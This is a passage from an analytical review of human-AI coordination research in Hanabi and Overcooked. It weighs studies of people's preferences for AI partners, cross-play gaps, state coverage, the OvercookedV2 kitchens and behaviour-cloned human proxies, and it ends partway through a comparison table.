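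The best predictor of ratings was instantaneous coordination (r = 0.33), which measures how much one player's action reveals about the partner's next action. Ratings were highest when instantaneous coordination was moderate. Action entropy was the second-best predictor (r = 0.30). It is higher when an agent spreads its moves more evenly over the 20 available actions.

The Off-Belief agents were among the best liked. Siu and colleagues conclude that people can prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one, which their 2021 study had left in doubt. People also scored higher with the Off-Belief agents than with the other-play and Any-Play agents, so their scores and preferences agreed. Scores between AI agents were misleading here, because the other-play and Any-Play agents had scored best with unrelated AI agents.

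In the 2025 study, participants gave the other-play agent and SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as support for their 2021 findings, but in 2021 people clearly preferred SmartBot. Participants' experience may explain the difference. In 2021, 19 of the 29 participants rated their experience above 5 out of 7, while in 2025 only 93 of the 241 rated their familiarity with Hanabi at 4 or higher. Novices in the 2021 study had also rated the two agents about equally.

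Siu and colleagues also emphasise that an agent's scores with other AI could predict a person's rating of it better than its score with that person. Their example is cross-play between agents trained by the same method, which correlated with ratings at r = 0.23. But that figure covers only the five learned agents, because handwritten agents don't have separate training runs. Each person's score also came from three games, and the luck of the deck affects Hanabi scores a lot. This random variation weakens the correlation between scores and ratings, even if people care about the score.

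### Throwing away a playable card

Siu and colleagues also counted moves that people would recognise as plain mistakes, such as discarding a card that hints have already shown to be playable. This reduces trust because the person can see the agent's cards and knows what hints it has received, so they know it had enough information to play the card. They may well have used one of the team's tokens to provide that information. Playing the card would have earned a point immediately, and if it is a 5, discarding it makes a perfect score impossible because the deck has only one 5 of each colour.

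A discard recovers a token, so the move could occasionally make sense. But to the person, it looks as if the agent ignored their help, so they have less reason to give another hint. Siu and colleagues add that people generally react more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

Participants had a button for marking a partner's move as questionable. Of the agent's discards that they marked, 13% involved a card that was certain to be playable given the agent's information. Of the plays they marked, 43% involved a card that was certain not to fit. These are large shares because such moves were very rare in the games between AI agents, though most of the complaints about discards were about something else.

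In the study, a rise of one percentage point in these discards goes with a fall of nine points in the teamwork rating. The seven agents in that calculation made the mistake on only 0% to 0.5% of turns, so the nine-point figure extrapolates to twice the range of the data. The two highest rates belong to HolmesBot and SmartBot, which differ from the learned agents in many other ways. The study supports a link between these discards and lower ratings, but does not show that the discards caused a drop of that size.

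### How much can seven agents show?

The behavioural measures describe the agents rather than the participants, so everyone who played with SmartBot, for example, has their own rating but the same value for SmartBot's action entropy.

| Agent | Average score with unrelated agents | Instantaneous coordination | Action entropy | Known playable cards discarded, % of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 12.5 | 0.163 | 2.76 | 0.1 |
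| Off-Belief, level 2 | 14.8 | 0.271 | 2.82 | 0.1 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 13.5 | 0.329 | 2.80 | 0.0 |
| Other-play | 16.4 | 0.357 | 2.74 | 0.1 |
| SmartBot | 10.4 | 0.370 | 2.73 | 0.4 |
| Any-Play | 16.1 | 0.442 | 2.65 | 0.2 |
| HolmesBot | 6.2 | 0.450 | 2.56 | 0.5 |
| RandomBot | 1.6 | 0.023 | 2.91 | 4.1 |

Excluding RandomBot leaves seven agents, so there are only seven values of each measure to compare, however many people took part. A correlation across seven agent averages must exceed about 0.75 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Siu and colleagues calculated significance as if every rating were separate evidence about the measure, so their very small p-values for the behavioural measures are not reliable.

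The seven agents aren't fully independent either. The three Off-Belief agents come from one method, and they have the lowest instantaneous coordination and highest action entropy of the seven. People liked these agents, so both measures were bound to correlate with the ratings. But people may have liked them because they take hints literally, or because of something else they have in common. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are strongly correlated, so they tested each one separately, but separate tests can't show which measures matter.

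Some results also depend heavily on which agents are in the sample. Action entropy correlates with ratings at −0.09 with RandomBot included and at 0.30 without it. Playing a card that the agent knows won't fit correlates with ratings at 0.33 with all eight agents, 0.06 without RandomBot, and −0.16 without both RandomBot and HolmesBot. These two bots lose so early that they seldom have enough information about a card to make this mistake.

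The small number of agents also makes the correlations look weaker than they might otherwise. A measure with one value per agent can't account for differences between people's ratings of the same agent, and ratings of even the strongest agents covered nearly the whole scale. A measure could therefore rank all seven agents correctly and still correlate only modestly with individual ratings.

The researchers randomly assigned agents to the 241 participants, so a difference in average ratings between two agents is probably due to the agents rather than to who played with them. To find out which behaviour people respond to, researchers would need more agents, or versions of one agent that differ in only one behaviour. They could also include other kinds of player, such as the language models that play Hanabi in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026).

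### What the researchers expect to carry over

Siu and colleagues do not expect their strongest predictors to hold in every setting. They suggest that people value varied actions in Hanabi because a partner that discarded every turn would be useless, but that people in a manufacturing task might want a partner that does exactly the same thing each time. They also think the level of instantaneous coordination that people like best probably depends on the task and the strategy.

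They have more confidence in task scores and in measures of obviously bad or good moves. Higher rewards are desirable by definition, and many tasks include moves that are worse than an available alternative, which they expect people with enough experience of the task to notice. They also warn that a good long-term move can look like a mistake, and propose that designers either train agents to avoid moves that look like mistakes or explain them to the partner beforehand.

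This argument is sensible, but the study gives it only limited support. In Hanabi, the measures that Siu and colleagues expect to transfer best to other settings were mostly weaker predictors of people's preferences than the ones they expect not to transfer. They also doubt that anyone will find a general-purpose reward for training good partners, because no measure strongly predicted preferences even in such a restricted game.

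### Measuring what people think of a partner

In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires to measure how people perceive working with an AI partner. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale covers how capable and cooperative the partner seemed during one piece of joint work, with statements such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve". The Teaming Perception Scale covers whether the person felt part of a team, and asks about their own contribution as well as the partner's.

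Attig and colleagues tested the scales in three studies with 409 people in total. In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games each with another person, a rule-based agent called Piers and a learned agent called Rainbow. The researchers predicted that students would rate the human partner highest, and Piers above Rainbow because Piers uses strategies derived from human play. They report that both scales distinguished between partners that differed in how well they cooperated.

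Rainbow learned Hanabi by playing with Piers, so it is a poor representative of learned agents. Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) found in *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents* that most agents of this type learn to play well only with the partners they trained with. A low rating for Rainbow would therefore be weak evidence of how people would rate an Off-Belief agent.

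The comparison with a human partner has a different problem, because when the students filled out the questionnaires, they knew whether they had played with a person or an artificial agent. Attig and colleagues told them only after the games, so this couldn't affect how they played, but it could have affected their ratings. Someone who has just learned that their partner was a fellow student may judge an odd discard more kindly.

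## Does a high score show that an agent is coordinating?

In the Hanabi studies, some people disliked the partner they had scored best with. One possible explanation is that a team's score is a poor measure of how well the partners work together. Two agents can score badly together even when they have no conventions to disagree about, and a person can score well with an agent that hardly helps. Studies of Overcooked have found signs of both problems.

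### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues adapted the cat-or-dog guessing game from *Off-Belief Learning* to show how agents can fail together even when their conventions don't clash. Alice again sees the pet and Bob must guess it, but Alice now presses one of several buttons, each of which controls two light bulbs, one for a cat and one for a dog. With buttons numbered from 0, button *a* lights bulb 2*a* for a cat and bulb 2*a* + 1 for a dog, so an even-numbered bulb means a cat whichever button Alice presses.

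Bob doesn't need to agree on anything with Alice beforehand. But if the Alice he trains with always presses button 0, he only sees bulbs 0 and 1. When a new Alice presses button 3 for a dog, bulb 7 lights up, which he never learned to respond to. Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs through self-play. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed with partners from other pairs. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with the Alice from every pair.

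The Button Game's scores look just like the lever game's, but the remedies are different. Varied practice is enough to solve the Button Game. In the lever game, an agent can't learn which of nine identical levers a stranger will pull, however much it practices.

### Practising from unfamiliar positions

Gessler and colleagues suspected that most failures in Overcooked were like those in the Button Game. They had played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues put online, and leaving plates on several counters was enough to disrupt the agents, even in Cramped Room. Some stood still in a corner, and others kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

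To test the idea, the researchers trained ten agents through ordinary self-play and another ten with varied starting states. For the second group, they ran games between every pair of agents and saved every tenth state, including where the cooks stood and what was in the pots. Each agent then practised with a copy of itself, starting each game from a randomly chosen saved state. The researchers collected new states ten times during training. Both groups had the same total amount of practice. No agent trained with a different one, but those in the second group practised in the kinds of situations a different partner might create.

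| Layout | Ordinary: self-play | Ordinary: cross-play | Gap | Varied starts: self-play | Varied starts: cross-play | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

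In two of the five kitchens, ordinary self-play agents already worked well with each other. In the other three, varied starting positions raised the cross-play score a lot, and no pairing still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that agents fail together in Overcooked mainly because of poor state coverage, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

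They also give a theoretical reason. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so each can work out good joint plans from the current state without knowing what happened before. If one cook sees the other going clockwise around the loop, it can do the same. Coordination breaks down only if the two pick plans that clash immediately.

### Is the original game really unsuitable?

The evidence is strong for Forced Coordination, where the gap between self-play and cross-play scores almost disappeared. But about 60% of the gap remains in Coordination Ring and 42% in Counter Circuit, so the paper's claim to have nearly closed it in every layout is overstated. The gap remains partly because the agents also improved when playing with copies of themselves, with some reaching around 300 points in Coordination Ring. As a share of the self-play score, cross-play rose from 45% to 74% in Coordination Ring and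 from 36% to 76% in Counter Circuit.

The experiment can't separate three possible causes of what remains. One is real conventions, since cooks can walk around a loop in either direction. The others are differences in skill between the agents and situations that the saved states still didn't cover.

The saved states also came from the same ten agents that the researchers later tested together, although strict zero-shot coordination doesn't allow designers to share anything from their training runs. The shared states may also have pushed all ten agents towards similar habits, which would raise cross-play scores for a reason other than state coverage. Collecting the states from one group of agents and testing a different group would be more convincing.

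The size of the gap also depends on how researchers train the agents. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a gap of 66 points for self-play agents in Cramped Room, where Gessler and colleagues found a gap of 2. A small gap doesn't always mean a high score. In the 2026 paper, Fictitious Co-Play agents scored 103 with themselves and 107 in cross-play in Counter Circuit. The 107 is far better than the 32 that self-play agents scored in cross-play, but well below the 158 they scored with themselves.

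All the partners were agents, which is the most important limitation for human-AI coordination. People vary more in skill and strategy than agents trained by one method. Gessler and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, where they say the original game did provide a hard test for ad hoc teamwork. Their conclusion is therefore narrower than it sounds. The human studies in Overcooked measured something useful, but it may mostly have been whether an agent copes with the unusual situations people create.

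This would fit the success of Fictitious Co-Play and strengthen the case that state coverage explains the human-aware agent's results. However, Gessler and colleagues did not test their agents with people.

Researchers still test zero-shot coordination in the original kitchens. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) tests its method on seven onion-soup layouts, once with the whole kitchen visible and once with a restricted view. Gessler and colleagues argue that restricting the view is not enough, because the cooks may still have nothing they need to tell each other.

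### What OvercookedV2 adds

In the new version of the game, OvercookedV2, the cooks need information that only one of them has. The kitchens used to test coordination have two possible recipes, each with three units of a single ingredient. A display shows which soup to make, but each cook can see only two squares in any direction, so usually only one can read it. The right soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. Without this penalty, a cook could ignore its partner, alternate between the two soups and still earn points for half of them.

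The game also chooses the recipe and the cooks' starting positions at random. Hiding information makes little difference in a game without chance, because two agents can memorise a fixed sequence of moves and carry it out without looking at each other.

Gessler and colleagues designed three types of kitchen, with two layouts of each. In one type, Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button to show it to its partner, but they lose a few points each time. Self-play agents avoid the penalty by inventing their own signal, such as putting a certain ingredient on the middle counter, which a partner they haven't trained with wouldn't understand.

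Test-Time Protocol Formation has no such button, but both cooks find out when a delivery was correct. They can use this feedback to agree on a protocol during play. For example, the informed cook might put a plate on the counter. Its partner makes onion soup, learns that this was right, and can make onion soup again the next time it sees a plate there. An agent that has fixed its signals in training can't agree on a new protocol with a stranger who uses different signals.

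In Demo Cook, the cooks have no button and get no feedback. The informed cook has to show what to make by starting to make it, and its partner has to notice which ingredient goes into the pot.

Ordinary self-play agents scored well over 100 in these kitchens when paired with copies of themselves. The table below shows the average cross-play scores, which are negative when the cooks delivered more wrong soups than right ones.

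| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

No method came close to solving all six. Fictitious Co-Play was the only one with a positive average everywhere, but it scored poorly when paired with itself. The results vary so much between pairings that small differences in the table mean little.

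Varied starting positions no longer fix most of the failures, which supports the claim that the new kitchens test more than state coverage. The exception is the simple Demo Cook layout, where varied starts tripled the score. This makes sense because agents can tell from an ingredient in the pot what the soup will be, without any prior agreement, much like the bulbs in the Button Game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses only this layout from OvercookedV2, so a high score there would not necessarily show that its agents had learned to communicate.

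The comparison may also be unfair to the existing methods. Gessler and colleagues trained Fictitious Co-Play with a pool based on eight self-play agents, while Strouse and colleagues had used 32. Gessler and colleagues did not test off-belief learning, which they expect to do well where a button can reveal the recipe. They also left tests with people to future work. People often show each other what to do by starting to do it, but the study did not measure how well two strangers would manage in these kitchens.

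### Counting what the cooks do for each other

OvercookedV2 changes the game so that a high score requires coordination. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original game but also measures how often one cook's action makes another cook's action possible.

The kitchen in Overcooked can be described as a list of facts, such as "there is an onion on the counter". Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before a cook can take it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. Two actions by different cooks are interdependent if the earlier one makes a precondition of the later one true.

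Suppose a person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the counter. The agent on the other side picks up the onion, which it could do only because the onion was there, and puts it in a pot. The two actions form a constructive interdependence if the team serves a soup containing the onion and the onion was not just passed back and forth. If the agent puts the onion back and the person picks it up again, the exchange achieves nothing, so it does not count as constructive.

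How much we can learn about these handovers from a score depends on the kitchen. Forced Coordination requires cooperation, because one cook has the onions and dishes while the other has the pots. In Counter Circuit, cooperation is optional, because either cook can make a whole soup alone.

Biswas and colleagues tested four agents in both kitchens. One was a Fictitious Co-Play agent (FCP), and the other three, MEP, HSP and COLE, used related methods that also train an agent with a varied population of partners. The agents' partners in the tests were imitation models from *ZSC-Eval* (2023), a toolkit for testing zero-shot coordination, and students at the researchers' university. Each cell in the table shows the average score and then the average number of constructive interdependencies.

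| Agent | Imitation model, Counter Circuit | Imitation model, Forced Coordination | People, Counter Circuit | People, Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 100 / 7.52 | 200 / 35.00 | 76.2 / 1.89 | 56.9 / 11.37 |
| MEP | 140 / 1.05 | 180 / 29.50 | 50.0 / 0.92 | 44.1 / 8.69 |
| HSP | 160 / 4.50 | 180 / 30.00 | 41.1 / 1.38 | 60.6 / 12.05 |
| FCP | 100 / 6.02 | 120 / 24.00 | 22.6 / 0.97 | 35.3 / 7.06 |

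When paired with imitation models in Counter Circuit, the two agents with the highest scores had the fewest constructive handovers. The paper reports the same handover numbers for MEP with these partners as for MEP playing with itself, although the scores differ, so one set may be a copying error.

When agents played with people in Counter Circuit, the teams made fewer than one constructive handover per soup, and the score barely correlated with the number of handovers (r = 0.19). In Forced Coordination, the correlation was strong (r = 0.81). Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score reliably measures cooperation when a task requires it.

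However, that correlation comes largely from the kitchen's layout. Every soup in Forced Coordination needs three onions and a dish from the other side, which makes four handovers. The averages for people match this almost exactly. COLE's 56.9 points, for example, are about 2.84 soups, which require about 11.4 handovers. Counting handovers there therefore adds almost nothing to counting soups. The strong correlation shows that the cooks passed the required items, but not that they chose to cooperate or adapted to each other.

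### A partner who keeps offering onions

Biswas and colleagues also paired each agent in Counter Circuit with a program that always put onions on the counter, leaving the agent to cook and serve them. COLE left 89% of these onions unused, and MEP left 76%. HSP and FCP used none, and their teams scored zero.

The researchers attribute this to how agents learn. Putting an onion on the counter for a partner helps only if the partner picks it up, and early in training the partner usually doesn't. Agents therefore settle on working alone before they discover that passing onions is faster.

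This may explain why the agents ignored the onions, but not why two of them scored zero, since each could have made soup alone. They may have got stuck because counters full of onions were unfamiliar, as the older agents did when Gessler and colleagues left plates around. If so, these zeros partly reflect poor state coverage. The score still correctly showed that the partnership had failed.

In Counter Circuit, the agents also left between 70% and 98% of people's offers unused. But the method counts any object placed where the other cook could use it as an offer, whatever the reason for putting it there. A person might put down an onion only to free their hands for a dish. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agents depended on such handovers, 37% to 41% of the offers went unused. So the figures for Counter Circuit probably overstate how often an agent ignored a deliberate attempt to cooperate.

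### How a person can carry an idle agent

In Cramped Room, a person can make every soup while the agent wanders about holding an onion, and each soup scores the same as if they had shared the work equally. Carroll and colleagues' cut-off of 220 points for a usable recording was roughly what one person could score alone there, so in a pair that just reached it, one player might have done all the work.

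A less extreme case is probably more common. If an agent brings onions but never fetches dishes, the person soon takes over the dishes. Because people make up for what the agent leaves out, the scores of a good and a bad agent differ less than their contributions do. A simple check would be to have the same people also play with a partner that never moves. Subtracting that score from their score with the agent would show how much the agent added.

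Asking people whether their partner cooperated doesn't fully solve the problem. In a longer version of the paper, Biswas and colleagues had participants play 16 one-minute rounds and rate their partner after each. In Counter Circuit, the average rating was 3.33 out of 5 for whether the partner had responded to their attempts to work together, and 3.31 for whether it had tried to work with them. Both are slightly but significantly above the neutral 3, although the tests treat 169 ratings from 31 people or fewer as independent. Biswas and colleagues infer that people can feel they are cooperating when their team's actions show little sign of it.

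Alternatively, the people may have been right and the measure may have missed some of the coordination. Two cooks who each take one pot and keep out of each other's way are coordinating, and so are two cooks who both walk clockwise around Coordination Ring, but neither pair has any constructive interdependencies. A low count shows only that the cooks rarely passed each other anything useful.

Biswas and colleagues also tried rewarding agents for constructive interdependencies during training, on top of the points for soup. Handovers increased and the score stayed about the same. They present this as a success because the agents cooperated more without scoring lower. But if passing onions is worthwhile because it is faster, more passing should also have raised the score. They tested this only in training runs, so it is unclear whether people would find these agents better partners.

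To show that their measure could apply outside cooking, the researchers describe an imaginary rescue in a burning house. A firefighter finds a victim, which allows a nurse to treat them. The example also shows that the measure depends heavily on the list of facts. If the nurse hands someone a medical kit to hold, takes it back and then uses it, the rule against passing objects back and forth would exclude a useful exchange. The researchers solve this by recording that the handover was temporary. Someone has to anticipate such cases for each new task, which is much easier in a kitchen with onions, dishes and soups.

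### Testing situations with an obvious answer

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, proposed testing specific behaviour instead of relying on average scores. They borrowed the idea of unit tests from software engineering, where programmers list unusual inputs and check that a program handles each one correctly. An agent can have a good average score and still fail badly in rare situations that may never come up in a study with a few dozen people.

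Their tests cover ten types of situation in Overcooked, each with several variations. Five concern the state of the kitchen, such as when a finished soup is on the counter and the agent should deliver it. Three depend on what the partner is doing, such as when the agent is blocking the partner's path and should move. In the last two, the partner stands still or acts at random, and the agent has to notice this over time and take over the partner's work.

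No trained agent passed more than 65% of the tests. A planning program with handwritten rules passed 86% of those about the kitchen, 95% of those about the partner's behaviour and 75% of those that require memory, so the tests were not impossibly hard. The best imitation models passed only 21%, 45% and 29% in the same three categories.

Knott and colleagues also started training games from positions in recordings of people playing together, much as Gessler and colleagues later did with positions from games between agents. The better state coverage generally helped agents pass more tests of reliability in unusual situations, but their average score with unfamiliar human models stayed the same or fell, depending on which kind of partner they had trained with. This complicates Gessler and colleagues' explanation, although their starting positions probably helped more because they came from the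 same agents they used as test partners.

Knott and colleagues' tests also exclude situations in which the right action is unclear. If a pot needs one more onion and both cooks have empty hands, for example, the agent could reasonably fetch either the onion or a dish, depending on what its partner prefers. Working out who does what is a large part of coordination, so an agent could pass every test and still coordinate poorly.

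The tests are publicly available, but no one appears to have published results from running them on agents from 2025 or 2026. The 65% figure therefore describes agents from 2021, and it is unclear how many of the same mistakes newer agents would make.

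## Can a model that imitates people stand in for them?

Much of the evidence from Overcooked and Hanabi comes from games in which a model trained to imitate people played in place of a person. Researchers use these models either to train agents before they play with people or to test trained agents. In the tests, researchers use the scores to judge which agent would work best with people.

A model used to train an agent only has to create situations that are useful practice. The partners in Fictitious Co-Play did not imitate people, and a third of them acted at random, but the agent that trained with them did well with people. A model used to test agents has to rank them in the same order as tests with people would. Scores can all be lower with the model than with people, as long as the drop is the same for every agent.

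One of the Hanabi models that Dizdarević and colleagues built was useful for training other agents but too weak to evaluate them. They trained it to clone human play from 1,000 two-player games. The clone averaged 2.12 points out of 25 with their human proxies and scored zero in at least half of its games. But an agent that practised first with copies of itself and then increasingly with a clone of this kind averaged 19.41.

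### How small mistakes grow

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy what people did in the situations they encountered. When the model plays by itself, its mistakes can lead it into situations that the human data doesn't cover. Suppose a cloned cook makes a mistake on one timestep in a thousand, measured on situations from human games, and a game lasts 400 timesteps. At that rate, the cook would make 0.4 mistakes per game on average. If each mistake wasted only one timestep, the loss would be too small to notice.

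But a mistake might leave the cook facing a row of plates that no human pair ever left on the counter. The model has no examples to follow there, so it may keep making mistakes until the game ends. Mistakes come halfway through the game on average, with about 200 timesteps left, so 0.4 mistakes per game could waste about 80 timesteps. The standard worst-case bound is e × T², where e is the error rate per timestep and T is the number of timesteps, which gives 0.001 × 400², or 160 timesteps. Both results grow with the square of the game's length, so a game twice as long could waste four times as many timesteps.

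These figures are pessimistic because many mistakes are harmless and a cook can often recover from the others. The damage would also vary widely around these averages. At this error rate, about two thirds of games would contain no mistakes, and a few would go wrong almost from the start.

Dizdarević and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Hanabi. When they mixed clones with stronger players, the teams tended either to do very well or to fail completely. Clones trained on all the available three-player games scored zero in about 71% of games with copies of themselves. The two-player clones, trained on more than twice as many games, scored zero in 11% and 18% of games. Hanabi's scoring exaggerates the problem, since a team that loses all its lives scores nothing.

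The recordings may have made this worse. The lowest score is 1 in the two-player data and 2 in the three-player data, so the clones were not trained on any game that ended at zero. They were probably trained on few games that were going badly, which is when a clone most needs examples of what people do next.

### Learning the examiner's faults

An agent trained with a model that imitates people can learn to exploit the model's flaws, because nothing in training distinguishes them from human habits. Suppose a cloned cook always steps aside because a few players did so in the recordings. An agent that practises with this clone could learn to keep walking when the clone is in its way. Its score with the clone would rise, but it would collide with the first person who didn't move.

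Carroll and colleagues built the training partner and the test proxy from different recordings so that an agent could not score well by exploiting the quirks of one set. The agent can still exploit faults that both models share, and two clones made by the same method from similar games may well get stuck in the same places.

Because of this problem, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left clone-trained agents out of their main comparison with a proxy in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*. Their method, GAMMA, trains an agent with many different partners produced by a generative model. Chaudhary and colleagues later searched a similar model for difficult partners.

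One version of GAMMA learns mainly from games between simulated cooks. Liang and colleagues then adjust the model with a small number of human games, find the settings that best describe those games, and draw training partners from near the average of those settings. The model can produce a range of players who all resemble people to some degree, whereas a single clone blends everyone in the recordings into one player.

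In Counter Circuit, the human-adjusted agent scored no better with the proxy at the end of training than an agent trained with an ordinary clone. But with real people, it averaged 91.1 points, while the clone-trained agent averaged 53.5. One participant complained that the clone-trained agent "didn't see the onions on the counter that I had placed".

Liang and colleagues conclude that the clone-trained agent had learned to exploit the proxy. The scores also fit a milder explanation. A clone shows an agent one typical way of playing, which prepares it for a proxy that plays similarly but not for 80 different people. Neither explanation easily accounts for the results in the study's other kitchen, where cooks can make onion or tomato soup. The clone-trained agent averaged 85.3 with people there and the human-adjusted agent 93.1, a difference that was not significant (p = .426). Exploitation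 is a risk, but it evidently doesn't ruin every agent that trains with a clone.

For Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues keep their proxies on a server so that nobody can train an agent with them. To show how well an agent can do with more access, they trained one with a clone made from the full set of recorded games, the same data they used to make the proxies. It averaged 22.59 in two-player games with the proxies, which average 22.76 when each plays with a copy of itself. Only games with people could show whether this agent is an excellent partner for the people in the recordings or has learned faults that the clone and the proxies share.

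### A partner that doesn't learn between games

Participants in the study by Liang and colleagues scored higher as they played more rounds. About half had described themselves as novices at Overcooked, so they were learning both the game and how their partner played. A fixed proxy plays the same way no matter how many games it has played.

A fixed model can still respond to its partner within a game. The Hanabi proxies keep a memory of the current game, so an unexpected hint can change what they do afterwards. But they learned from separate games, and they can't adapt over several games to a partner who always hints at the newest card first. A group of friends would notice this habit by the second or third game.

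Some agents learn between games, which makes it matter more that the proxy does not. In *PECAN*, Lou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built an Overcooked agent that uses its earlier games with a partner to class the partner's skill as low, medium or high, then adjusts its play for the next game. A proxy suits this agent well because the proxy's skill never changes. A human novice may have moved up a class by the fifth game, so the agent and the novice would be adjusting to each other.

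### Building better proxies for Hanabi

Dizdarević and colleagues made the most thorough attempt so far to address the first of these weaknesses. They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live and built four proxies, two for each number of players.

They began with behaviour cloning, and shuffled the colours in the recordings to give the models more varied examples.

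They then let each clone improve through self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Training minimises this quantity:

L = (1 − λ) × L(self-play) + λ × D(clone ‖ proxy)

The first term gets smaller as the proxy learns to score more points. The second, D, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the original clone and the improved proxy differ in the probabilities they give to each possible action. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly this penalty counts.

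Suppose that in some position the clone plays a card 60% of the time and gives a hint 40% of the time. If self-play moves the proxy to 70% and 30%, D is only about 0.02. If the proxy almost stops hinting, at 99% and 1%, D rises to about 1.2. So the proxy can lean towards better moves with little penalty, but the penalty is large if it abandons something that people often do.

The researchers set λ to 0.3 and 0.2 for the two-player proxies and to 0.1 and 0.15 for the three-player ones. They also trained agents from the same clones with λ set to zero. These agents soon lost the ability to play well even with copies of themselves, and when they began to recover, their habits did not fit the proxies'. The researchers did not see this collapse with other training settings, but the agents' poor fit with the proxies shows why some tie to human play is necessary.

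With the penalty in place, self-play cut the share of three-player games that scored zero from about 71% to 0.3%. The two-player proxies averaged 22.6 and 23.0 with copies of themselves, close to the 23.1 that people averaged in the recordings. The three-player proxies averaged 20.9 and 21.2, still about two points below people.

This made the proxies slightly worse at imitation. In recordings that the researchers had set aside, the two-player clones chose the same action as the person 67% of the time and the proxies 63%. With three players, the clones matched the person 51% of the time and the two proxies 43% and 44%. A typical two-player game gives each player about 33 turns, so a proxy would have chosen a different move from the person on about 12 of them.

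A proxy may still play like people when its top choice differs from the person's move, because a Hanabi position often has several reasonable moves and two experts would also disagree. In two-player games, the person's move was among the proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time. In three-player games, it was among the six most likely 87% to 88% of the time.

Dizdarević and colleagues also compared how much players knew about a card when they played it, and how often they gave a hint when they could. The proxies almost matched people on both. But these are averages over whole games, and players with different habits could have the same averages. Siu and colleagues found that when people complained about a partner, it was often about rare, obvious mistakes, such as playing a card that certainly wouldn't fit. Neither average shows whether the proxies make such mistakes more often than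 people do.

Dizdarević and colleagues argue that the data contains a variety of styles because the H-Group conventions, which all the recorded players follow, are a large collection of techniques that players mix according to their skill. But all of that variety comes from one community, and every check of the proxies used either these recordings or clones made from them. The proxies still need to be tested with people, and the researchers suggest comparing people's experience of playing with a proxy to their experience of playing with a human partner.

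### Predicting people and playing with them

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses the proxies to test agents. Developers can use 3,079 of the recorded games to build an agent. They then register their evaluation in advance and receive a key that allows one set of 1,000 games with the proxies. In an optional second part, the agent predicts people's actions in games that nobody outside the project has seen.

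The first results are below. Prediction loss is low when an agent gives high probability to the moves people made. In the two-player game, giving all 20 actions equal probability would result in a loss of about 3.0.

| Agent | Two players: average score | Two players: prediction loss | Three players: average score | Three players: prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 | not tested | not tested |
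| Trained with a clone | 19.41 | 10.82 | 11.89 | 29.89 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 | 11.55 | 5.97 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 7.81 | 12.87 | 6.40 |
| Clone improved by self-play with a penalty | 12.76 | 0.96 | 14.03 | 0.80 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 | 6.34 | 8.60 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 0.86 | 3.31 | 0.70 |

The Off-Belief agent, which starts by taking hints literally and adds conventions level by level, used no human data and came first with two players. The agent trained with a clone came second, but predicted people's moves far worse than an even guess. The clone predicted people better than any other agent in the table, but was the worst partner. Across the seven two-player agents, the rank correlation between partnering well and predicting well was about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few agents.

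An agent that trains with a clone can work well with people yet predict their moves poorly, because it learns which moves go well with a humanlike partner, and these need not be the moves a person would make in its place. In Dizdarević and colleagues' test recordings, two-player agents of this type picked the person's move about 25% of the time, compared with 46% for the clones. The agents' loss of 10.82 makes them look much worse than that, because training also led them to give almost no probability to the moves they didn't favour.

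The clone, by contrast, predicts well in positions from human games, where the researchers measured its loss, but plays badly in positions that its own mistakes create. A good prediction score is therefore not enough to show that a model can stand in for people in tests either.

Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that existing methods can't make effective use of a small amount of human data. The clone-trained agent came second in the two-player game, which suggests these methods can make some use of it, but the agent fell well behind in the three-player game. Fictitious Co-Play scored low, despite having done well with people in Overcooked. Its result is harder to interpret because the researchers trained only one such agent for each number of players.

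The leaderboard measures success with proxies, but results from human participants support one of its rankings. In the 2025 study by Siu and colleagues, participants scored higher with Off-Belief agents than with an other-play agent, and the proxies ranked the two methods in the same order. This agreement covers only one pair of methods, though it is a little more impressive because most of the participants were not experts in any set of conventions.

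### Do people and proxies rank agents alike?

Researchers have compared proxies with people more often in Overcooked, where several studies tested the same agents with both.

| Study | Result with imitation models | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
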